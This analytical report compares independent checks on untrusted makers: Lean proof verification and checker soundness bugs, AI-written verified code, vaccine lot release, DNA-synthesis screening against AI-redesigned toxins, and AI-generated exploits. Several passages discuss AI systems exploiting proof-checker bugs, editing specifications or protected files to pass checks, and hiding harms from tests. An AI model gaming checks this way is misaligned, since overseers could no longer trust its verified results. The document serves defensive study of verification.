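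Henry Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem concerns the results that programs compute, but a similar argument covers their use of memory. If a tool could always tell whether a program will ever write outside its permitted memory, it could also tell whether any program that stays within its memory finishes. Adding one illegal write at the very end of such a program creates a new program that breaks the rule exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no tool can tell whether a program finishes for every program.

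No scanner can sort all programs into safe and unsafe without ever making a mistake or giving up. But a defender only needs to prove that one particular program is safe, and this limit doesn't prevent that. A checker that rejects every program without a valid proof will reject some harmless ones, but it will not accept one that breaks the safety policy.

Every sound system of rules leaves some safe programs without a proof. If every safe program had one, a tool could decide whether any program was safe, which is impossible. It would run the program and watch for an illegal write while searching through all possible proofs, and one of the two would eventually succeed. But the maker can usually write a different program. For example, if it cannot prove that a name is short enough, it can add a length check just before the copy. Necula noted that inserting such checks makes proofs easier to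 find automatically.

But a check of this kind may only hide a symptom without fixing the underlying bug, as many of Codex's checks did in PatchBench. With enough local checks, a program could provably stay within its memory and still give wrong answers.

### Harm outside the specification

Patches C and D both satisfy the 64-byte formula, but C locks out legitimate users and D weakens the administrator login. Ruling them out requires two more properties.

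| Patch | Never writes outside the 64 bytes | Accepts names of up to 64 bytes and refuses longer ones | Leaves all other behaviour as it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct fix | True | True | True |
| B: blocks only the reported input | **False** | **False** | True |
| C: rejects legitimate names | True | **False** | True |
| D: correct fix with an unrelated change | True | True | **False** |

The last property is especially useful for patches, because the old program supplies most of the specification. It excludes D even if nobody has thought about administrator logins. Sarker and Lahiri compared old and new versions on chosen inputs, whereas a proof would cover all inputs. But the property would also require the patch to preserve any backdoor in the old program, and proving that two large programs behave alike can be much harder than proving a limit on one copy. It also can't be used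 for a newly written program, which has no old version to compare with.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as behaviour. Suppose the specification for a login program requires only that it accept a password exactly when it matches the stored one, with no requirement about timing. A program that compares the two letter by letter and stops at the first difference meets this specification for every possible input. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly, so an attacker who can time the replies may find the letters one by one. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from about 209 billion (26^8) to 208 (8 × 26).

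Many errors turn up in code that the proofs do not cover. Ten AI agents wrote the compression library lean-zip in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check proofs. One of their theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone doesn't cover files made by other programs, which is what an attacker would send. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged could also satisfy it.

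kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library. A Claude agent, which did not know that the code came with proofs, ran about 106 million fuzzing tests in roughly 19 hours. It found no memory flaws in the verified code, which is an impressive result for this type of software. It did find that a tiny archive claiming an enormous size would crash the program, because nobody had verified the part that reads archives. It also found a memory overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and that the proofs assume is correct.

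*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries known for being formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen, the company behind libcrux, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has not yet verified all the code and that its documentation lists what it has proved. That is a fair answer to anyone who reads the documentation, but many users will see only the word "verified". *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) adds that the proofs apply to an automatic translation of the source code, which can differ from the original in ways that affect security.

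Proving properties of the compiled program, as Necula did, is one way to avoid the translation problem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the two firms believe is the first published proof to cover everything a compiled program does as it runs on Linux on an ordinary PC processor. Such a proof would also deal with patch E, because it would be about the program that users run.

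Verification can find errors that ordinary use misses. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a bug in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, that produced a few wrong bytes when a program requested its output in several pieces. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing implementations. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a larger effort that found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities, probably because earlier testing had been good. The proofs still guaranteed, for each verified function, that certain kinds of error cannot occur on any input.

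### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Lean's *kernel*, the part that checks proofs, accepted it, as did nanoda, a separate checker written in a different language. The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's bug already had a fix, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old. Lean's developers, led by de Moura, produced a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving the report. According to Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 (2026), the kernel bug could have been used to "prove" any theorem.

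The mathematician and computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as a reason to doubt independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he said he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof system's own kernel had missed, and he recommended kernels with fewer built-in rules. Two days later de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's case for a smaller kernel is still sound, because fewer rules leave fewer places for mistakes.

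If a proof must pass two checkers, an attacker has to find a false proof that both accept. The second checker helps only against bugs it doesn't share with the first. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the Lean kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean included four additional checkers by October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof. Developers then used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, so that a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime would be unlikely to affect both versions.

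The files that contain a proof can also be dangerous, because Lean files can run arbitrary code while they compile. A malicious maker could try to tamper with the checker or the display instead of fooling the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) demonstrates a bug that made a very short false proof appear checked. A defender should therefore compile the files on an isolated machine, export the bare proof to a file that cannot run code, and check the export elsewhere.

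### The Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than any reviewer could read, but specialists certified it the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their grounds:

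- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports how long some of these checks took. The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. Nanoda checked it in under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64.

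Claude helped find the proof and wrote one of the programs that checked it, and Sutherland used Claude to run the checks. A defender who completely distrusted Claude would discount some of this evidence. But people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks from the published files. The case is strong evidence that defenders can check an enormous proof from a maker they do not trust.

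Mathematics is an easier case than software because the statement of a theorem is usually short and agreed in advance. The Riemann hypothesis is that a certain function equals zero only at some known points and at points whose real part is one half. Stating it takes one line of Lean, using definitions already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof, so the maker of the proof could not adjust it.

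Even short statements can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would come to light, since no valid proof exists. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version used a subtraction that stops at zero, which let 3 + 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because the misstated theorem is true.

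Longer statements are harder to examine. Xena reports that a recent Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that nobody had yet claimed to have checked all the important ones. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

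A maker's written explanation can also differ from what the computer checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. The Lean proof still proves its theorem. A defender who receives a verified patch should rely on the formal property the computer checked, not on the AI's description of it.

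A specification for a web browser or mail server would be closer to the 5,600 lines than to the single line. No agreed specification exists for either, and any that was written would change with every release. Specifying a detection rule is even harder, because nobody can write a formula that separates malware from all other software.

### AI-written verified software

Proofs about software used to require a great deal of labor. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, had taken around 20 person-years.

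AI has quickly reduced the effort of producing such proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received specifications and had to write both the program and the proof. They succeeded on 82.2 per cent of tasks in Dafny, which automates much of the proving; 44.2 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs; and 26.8 per cent in Lean. Six months later, *WybeCoder* (2026) reported that combining automatic provers with AI-written proofs raised the success rate on another set of Lean tasks from 15 to 55 per cent at small budgets.

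Success rates are higher when the program already exists and the AI has to supply only the proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 such tasks from nine Rust projects. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 17 per cent of them working on its own, and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 94 per cent, at an average of about 15 minutes and $13.70 per task. On 460 tasks that came without ready-made intermediate results, Opus 4.5 completed 87 per cent, but the average cost rose to $52. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), a general coding agent proved every result it was given, including all 217 in a set of safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries.

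*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) comes closest to everyday software. Its system verified existing cryptographic code without changing its behavior, in 11.4 hours and for $466.99. People first had to supply a trusted library of basic facts and a statement of what each public function must do. The researchers also checked that the AI had not dropped any required proofs, edited protected files or copied an old proof from the project's history. A defender needs the same precautions, because an AI that can edit the specification can make almost any program pass.

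Whole projects are still difficult. In *Vero* (2026), agents had to write the code and proofs for entire software repositories in Lean, and on the harder ones they often made changes that broke existing proofs elsewhere. All of these programs were in languages that suit verification. The flaws in PatchBench were in large C and C++ programs, so success on small Rust functions is weak evidence of how often an AI could prove that a patch for one of them is correct.

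### Verified software as a safety plan

Proponents argue that verification is becoming necessary as well as practical, because AI is making flaws much easier to find and most existing software wasn't built to withstand that much scrutiny. If AI can also write programs with proofs, those programs could replace the most important software before attackers exploit it. In a March talk, *Lean* (2026), de Moura summed up the lean-zip result as "Not tested. Proved." Another of his talks, also titled *Lean* (2026), reports that Signal and two partners announced a project in April to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code.

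In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that people should rely on powerful AI only through systems that carry proofs of meeting human requirements. The AI could be far more capable than its users, who would need to trust only the requirements and the proof checker.

Some sceptics expect the checker to fail. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards a model for finding bugs in Lean. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) records a $256 bet between two supporters of formal methods, Max and Thomas. Max expects that within a year somebody will publish a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result that passes the standard checks and survives at least 48 hours of expert attention. Thomas also expects AI systems to cheat, but thinks experts will notice quickly. They can inspect the exported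 proof with many tools, and a trick that gets past one tends to look odd in another. Both want developers to strengthen Lean before relying on it to contain hostile AI.

Thomas's argument is stronger when the statement to be proved is short, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Thomas admits to saying little about misleading specifications, which are probably the greater danger for software. Proofs are therefore most useful for small components with high privileges and stable requirements, such as the code that unpacks suspicious files for an antivirus engine. For such components, a defender can write the safety policy once, keep it out of the AI's reach and apply it to every later patch.

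Andrew Dickson raised a different objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about a mathematical model, so its conclusion holds in the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Models of processors are usually very accurate, though attackers have sometimes exploited the physics of a chip to change data that its design should have protected. No comparable model of the human body exists, so nobody can prove from a vaccine's design that it will be safe and effective.

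## How biological countermeasures are independently tested

Nobody can prove from a vaccine's design that it is safe, so regulators require tests of the product itself. Researchers test a new vaccine in laboratories, animals and people before regulators license it. An official body then checks each production batch, or *lot*, before the maker may sell it. This check, called *lot release*, became much stricter after a 1955 disaster in which the maker's own safety tests had not detected the danger.

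### The Cutter incident

Manufacturers made Jonas Salk's polio vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with a chemical. The US government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, the day researchers announced that a large trial had succeeded. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting polio in children who had received vaccine from the California company Cutter Laboratories, some of whose lots contained live virus.

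Those lots had passed the mandatory safety tests, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a historical review. By its count, 120,000 children received live virus, 70,000 developed mild polio, 200 were permanently disabled and ten died. *Current and next-generation formulation strategies for inactivated polio vaccines* reports 220,000 infections, 164 cases of paralysis and ten deaths. The higher infection count probably includes relatives and neighbours who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

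*The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006), a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, describes several causes, including a killing process that the manufacturers did not fully understand and a weak testing scheme. Even a careful test of a small sample can easily miss a rare contaminant. Suppose a 1,000-litre lot contains one live virus particle per litre, scattered at random. A half-litre sample has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. But if each dose is one millilitre, about 1,000 of the million doses contain live virus.

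A more sensitive test would not have been enough. Companies sent the government records only for the lots they wanted to sell, so officials could not see how often a company had failed to kill the virus. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the government laboratory responsible for vaccines, independently tested samples from Cutter and found live virus, but the government licensed the company's vaccine anyway.

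The government suspended polio vaccination in May and resumed it under tighter rules. It moved responsibility for vaccines to a new division of the National Institutes of Health and required more precise safety testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took over that responsibility in 1972.

### How a regulator releases a lot

FDA's *Lot Release* describes a process that starts before the agency licenses a product:

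1. The agency and the manufacturer agree on a protocol, which lists the tests that every future lot must pass. The agency also draws up a plan for confirmatory tests of its own.
2. After licensing, the manufacturer tests each lot.
3. The manufacturer sends the agency the protocol, its results and, generally, samples of the lot.
4. The agency reviews the records and may test the samples.
5. The agency releases the lot or refuses it. When the agency has placed a product under lot release, the manufacturer may not distribute any lot before then.

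The federal rules in *21 CFR Part 610* make it harder for a manufacturer to repeat a test until it passes. The manufacturer must complete every manufacturing step that could affect a test's result before running that test, and it must consider all results. It may disregard a result only after establishing that the test was invalid for reasons unrelated to the product.

The European equivalent is Official Control Authority Batch Release, or OCABR. A country may require an official laboratory to test each batch of a vaccine and review its records before sale, in addition to the manufacturer's own tests. According to Sciensano, Belgium's public health institute, the authorities issue a certificate if the results are satisfactory. Other member states must accept that certificate. EDQM (2025), the European body that coordinates the laboratories, summarises this as one batch, one testing and one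 certificate. The authorities can also nullify a certificate, and EDQM's *EU Administrative Procedure for Official Control Authority Batch Release* (2024) includes a standard notice for doing so.

Many countries lack laboratories that can test every vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2021) therefore treats a review of the manufacturer's summary records as the minimum check, which testing may supplement. South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, adopts the same minimum in its *Guideline for Lot Release of Human Vaccine* (2021) and may also consider a release certificate from another country's authority.

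| System | Review of the maker's records | Tests by an official laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | Every lot, unless the product is exempt | According to the agency's plan for the product |
| OCABR, where a country requires it | Every batch | Every batch |
| WHO's advice to national authorities | Every lot | Optional |

Testing a sample protects much better against a dishonest maker than reviewing the maker's records. A reviewer may notice a drift in the results or a missing test, which helps catch honest errors, but a careful liar can write consistent records. Testing provides evidence that doesn't depend on the maker's word, as long as the sample came from the lot on sale, and in the FDA's system the manufacturer supplies the sample.

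WHO partly closes that gap for vaccines supplied through United Nations agencies. Before it approves such a vaccine, two laboratories test lots in parallel, and if their results disagree, WHO asks for the national laboratory's results. It then retests approved vaccines every year (WHO, 2020). It asks manufacturers which lots they have supplied to countries and chooses some itself, usually two or three close to their expiry dates. A manufacturer that prepares one good lot for the examiners and ships something else therefore runs some risk of discovery.

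Independent laboratories also need a way to compare their measurements. A vaccine's strength cannot be determined by weighing it, so laboratories measure its effect on cells or animals, and the results vary between laboratories. A *reference standard* is a stable sample with an agreed value that each laboratory tests alongside the product. Suppose one laboratory measures 90 for a vaccine and 60 for the standard, while another measures 150 and 100. Both have found the vaccine to be one and a half times as strong as the standard, even though their raw numbers differ. A WHO expert committee establishes the international standards, so manufacturers do not choose the standard their own products are compared with.

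Lot release does not cover every biological product. In a 1993 notice, the FDA explained that better methods of purification and analysis, together with years of inspections and tests, had made it unnecessary to release every lot of some products. According to FDA guidance, the agency later ended lot-by-lot release for well-characterised therapeutic monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets. Companies now use AI to design such antibodies. Manufacturers still have to test each lot, but the FDA does not normally release it. The exemption makes sense for a manufacturer with a consistent process and a good record, but a regulator that distrusted the manufacturer might want to reinstate the official tests.

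### The first US tests for COVID-19

In early February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent its new COVID-19 test to state public health laboratories. The test used a fluorescent signal to detect three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. Several laboratories first ran it on samples without the virus and got a signal anyway, mainly from N3 and to a lesser extent N1.

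The CDC's investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV) real-time RT-PCR diagnostic panel*, found two unrelated causes of false positives. The N3 component had a design flaw that let two of its ingredients stick to each other and produce a signal without any virus, even if they were made in a clean factory. The N1 design was sound, but synthetic genetic material had contaminated its ingredients while they were in a research laboratory for a quality check. Retesting the design could not have revealed this contamination.

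The same organisation had designed, made and distributed the test. The outside laboratories found the fault within days because they checked the kit before using it on patients, but most then had no working test for weeks. In late February, federal officials let them leave out N3.

*Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination* reports a similar problem in Europe, where commercially made batches of test ingredients contained synthetic control material, which delayed testing in several countries. User laboratories again found the contamination. A kit from a different supplier is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems if each supplier handles the same control material in the same rooms as its products.

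Checking for false signals requires only a sample without virus. Comparing how well tests detect the virus is harder, and early in the COVID-19 pandemic each developer measured its own test with its own material. The FDA later sent developers a common *reference panel*, a set of samples that included some with undisclosed contents, and published the results in September 2020. All the tests had received emergency authorisation, but the most sensitive could detect the virus at concentrations more than a thousand times lower than the least sensitive could.

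The FDA had a National Cancer Institute laboratory independently evaluate antibody tests, which show whether somebody has had the infection. The laboratory's usual panel contained 30 samples with antibodies and 80 without. By the rule of thumb used earlier for detection rules, even a test that recognised all 30 positive samples might miss up to about 10 per cent of such cases. The panel was useful for identifying bad tests quickly but much less useful for ranking good ones.

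### The Paraphrase Project

DNA manufacturers screen orders mostly by comparing them with the sequences of known dangerous genes. AI can redesign a protein so that its sequence differs from the original but its predicted shape stays much the same. In late 2023 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft began to examine whether this had created a gap in screening. The team published its results in *Science* in October 2025.

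Researchers used AI to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing roughly 76,000 variants, and submitted their DNA sequences to screening software. They worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the variants.

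These tools would have seemed almost perfect on a conventional test set of known dangerous sequences. They had a gap that nobody had planted, and it stayed hidden until somebody drew test cases from outside the usual collection.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and government bodies, during which software vendors wrote and distributed patches. The team treated the problem like a serious software flaw and delayed publication until the patches were in wide use.

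Ticong reports that the upgrades raised average detection to 72 per cent of all variants. Science News reports that the patched software failed to flag about 3 per cent, but that figure covers only the designs that computer predictions rated most likely to work. Many of the other designs might never have produced a harmful protein, and a company that flagged all of them would probably have to investigate more harmless orders.

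The 3 per cent figure depends on the accuracy of those predictions. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall says that making the proteins would be an important reality check, but that international treaties against biological weapons might rule it out. Researchers have since tested harmless proteins instead. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes an experiment with Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience in which AI-redesigned proteins predicted to have the right structure did not necessarily still work. This is reassuring about the designs that got through, though harmless proteins may be an imperfect guide to harmful ones.

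In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) retested four patched tools on a harder task, with much shorter DNA sequences. Two performed well without further changes. One of the others missed too many harmful sequences and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. The team concluded that patched tools are effective against the protein-design models in wide use.

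That conclusion needs some qualification because the researchers built the test only from those of their earlier designs that at least three of the four tools had already flagged. This was a reasonable way to find out whether shorter sequences cause problems, but it left out the designs that had been hardest to detect. The test was also not fully held out, since the designs came from the collection used to develop the original patches. Several of the researchers work for companies that make or use screening software, so they have the access needed to fix it but also an interest in the result.

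Wittmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method recognises dangerous proteins by their resemblance to those on the list, so it would miss a working protein that resembled none of them. Current models appear largely unable to design such proteins. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a protein does instead, starting with toxins as the easiest case, but no such system is ready for use yet.

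### Sharing the dangerous test data

Other researchers need the Paraphrase data to check the results, but the data might also help someone get past the screening. The team gave control of it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to grant access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the scheme running. The arrangement includes provisions for releasing material once the risk has fallen and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

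The arrangement makes the research less open, because most readers of the paper cannot repeat the experiment. But the restricted data can also serve as a held-out test for new screening software, an advantage that Microsoft does not stress. The vendors that used the data to write their patches have already seen it, so testers will need a steady supply of new cases.

### Shared tests for screening software

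The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built a supply of test sequences for tools that detect dangerous sequences, starting with a comparison of tools from six developers. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST sent the developers test sequences without the answers. Every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97 per cent of all sequences correctly. When a tool disagreed with NIST about a sequence, it was usually the only one that did, either because its method differed or because its developer defined a dangerous sequence differently.

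Since August 2025 NIST has supplied a new set of 1,000 sequences every month through IBBIS and two other organisations. DNA companies mark each sequence "flag" or "no flag", and NIST's partners grade 400 of the answers, half for dangerous sequences and half for harmless ones. To pass, a company must catch more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and get more than 75 per cent of its graded answers right. In July 2026 the median company caught 96.75 per cent and got 97.88 per cent right.

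These pass marks allow few misses but many false alarms. A company that caught all 200 dangerous sequences could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. Another could pass after missing nine dangerous sequences, even if all nine came from a single class that its software could not detect at all. The medians also don't show how the lowest-scoring companies performed.

A good score on a prepared test does not show how a company treats a real order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a small piece of DNA from a dangerous virus, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that many companies did little or no screening at the time. In 2025 NIST ran a similar experiment under its own name, ordering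 fragments of viral genomes that it needed for reference materials. Providers asked questions before supplying nine of the twelve orders and processed the other three without follow-up. NIST suggests that in those three cases the provider may have not screened the order, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Because the last of these is acceptable, the experiment shows that practice varies but does not give a failure rate.

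The tests also need a shared definition of what the screening software should flag. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) argues that without one, nobody can evaluate screening or enforce a requirement to do it. The definition must be practical enough for different organisations to reach the same decision about the same order, and a phrase such as "capable of increasing disease" is too vague for that.

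There is more agreement about how to screen customers. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, find that recent guidance agrees on verifying every customer's identity and doing further checks on anyone who orders a dangerous sequence, including whether the customer and the intended use are legitimate. Customer screening catches some orders that sequence screening misses, since a provider may turn away a customer with a false identity whatever the order contains.

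Much of this is still voluntary in the United States. The government had made screening a condition of federal research funding, but a 2025 presidential order called for revising or replacing that framework. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* (2026) found no replacement as of that spring, although members of Congress had introduced bills on the subject. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* calls for a legal requirement. Although a vaccine manufacturer cannot sell a lot that fails lot release, a DNA company can stay in business if it fails NIST's test or never takes it.

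Twist Bioscience has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and James Diggans of Twist thinks that the number of people trying to misuse DNA synthesis may be very close to zero. He may be right, but the number of referrals would be just as low if a few dangerous orders had gone unnoticed.

### AI-designed medicines in trials

Regulators require the same evidence for a medicine whether a person or an AI designed it.

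| Stage | Who or what receives the product | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Cells and purified proteins | Does it act on its target? |
| Animals | Usually at least two species | Is it safe enough to try in people? |
| Phase 1 trial | Tens of volunteers | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 trial | Tens to hundreds of people | Does it seem to work? |
| Phase 3 trial | Hundreds to tens of thousands of people | Does it work better than the alternative, and how often does it cause harm? |
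| After licensing | The public | Are there rare or late harms? |

Many AI designs already fail at the laboratory stage. NIST and its partners measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models and found that performance differed considerably between methods. In a later project with the company Profluent, they tested about 40,000 variants in just over two months. Experiments on this scale let an independent laboratory check an AI's predictions directly, at least for properties measurable in a test tube.

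Few AI-designed products have reached the later stages of testing. The closest to a completed case is SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022 after a phase 3 trial with about 4,000 adults. Scientists at the University of Washington designed its protein particle on a computer, but with older methods than today's AI models. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the treatment lasted only 12 weeks.

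Antibodies have advanced further in clinical trials. In late 2025 Generate:Biomedicines moved GB-0895, an asthma antibody it had engineered with AI, into phase 3. The company's COVID-19 antibody, which is closer to a biosecurity countermeasure, had reached phase 1. By the start of 2026, no regulator had approved a drug designed by a modern generative model.

Some countermeasures cannot go through the usual phase 3 trial because researchers are not allowed to deliberately expose volunteers to a deadly agent, and natural cases may be too rare to study. Since 2002 the FDA has been able to approve such products based on well-controlled animal studies, combined with safety trials in people. This leaves more doubt about whether the product will work in an emergency, and that doubt is harder to accept when an untrusted AI designed the product.

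In 2025 the FDA announced plans to replace some animal tests of antibodies with laboratory and computer models. Good models could be faster than animal tests and more relevant to people. But if the AI that designed an antibody, or a closely related AI, also predicted the antibody's safety, the safety test would no longer be independent of the design.

### What software defenders lack

Vaccine lots differ even when nobody makes a mistake, because manufacturers grow vaccines in living cells or assemble them from biological materials. Testers therefore can't verify a lot by looking for an exact match, as they can with the hash of a reproducible software build, and regulators have to decide how much variation is acceptable. This gives a dishonest manufacturer some room to hide a change within the normal range.

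Testing is also slower, because a phase 3 trial has to wait to see which participants fall ill. Lot release need not add much delay. European official laboratories prepared their methods during the COVID-19 vaccine trials and were ready to release the first batches on the day each vaccine was authorised.

Medicine has institutions that software mostly lacks. Official laboratories have their own staff, samples and equipment, and the law lets a regulator keep a product off the market. An open-source maintainer can also refuse a patch, but often has to examine it alone and unpaid, with no laboratory to send it to. Europe also requires every member state to accept one official test, so each country doesn't have to repeat the work. Software projects that share a component could similarly rely on one test if they trusted a common tester.

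Medical testing is not fully independent of manufacturers. They usually pay for the trials of their own products, write the trial plans and collect the data. FDA statisticians often reanalyse individual patient records, which can expose errors and some kinds of fraud, but they rely on the records the manufacturer collected. Manufacturers also know in advance which tests each lot has to pass, because they agreed to them before licensing. Only the reference-panel samples with undisclosed contents resemble a held-out test.

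### Harms that a trial could miss

Trials are good at finding common harms that appear soon after treatment, but much worse at finding rare ones. If 3,000 people receive a vaccine and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows that trials can be too small to confirm a rare harm, even when no one intends to hide it. In trials before its US approval in 1998, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999, after wider use revealed one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants. The trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants.

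A harm can also appear after a trial has ended, or affect mainly people excluded from it, such as pregnant women or patients with several illnesses. Honest designers cause such harms by accident, and regulators look for them by following trial participants for longer and collecting reports after licensing. A designer who intended harm would have good reason to choose harms that trials miss, and a larger trial of the same kind of people would detect only some of them.

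A diagnostic test could have a hidden gap, performing well on every sample in a trial but failing on a strain that the trial did not include. Laboratories can reduce this risk by using tests from unrelated designers and regularly trying them on newly collected samples.

There is no public evidence that anyone has hidden a deliberate harm in a licensed vaccine or drug. Doing so would presumably be difficult, since AI models in NIST's experiments often failed to predict even whether a redesigned protein would keep its ordinary function. That protection could weaken as models improve. Regulators could prepare by asking a team independent of the designer to explain each unusual feature of a product, much as a careful reviewer wants a reason for every line of a patch.

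## How fast to deploy, and who answers for the decision

A regulator can hold back a vaccine lot until the tests are finished, but a company that holds back a software patch leaves a known flaw open to attackers. If the company installs the patch at once, nobody has had time to find out whether the patch itself is bad.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

AI has made it cheap to work backwards from a patch to an attack. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models on Windows flaws that Microsoft had already patched. SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview produced its first working proof of concept in 31 minutes. Within 18 hours it had produced eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user control of the machine. They cost roughly $2,000 each, according to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities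 in hours*. Some publicly available Claude models also succeeded, though less often. By comparison, a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's machines.

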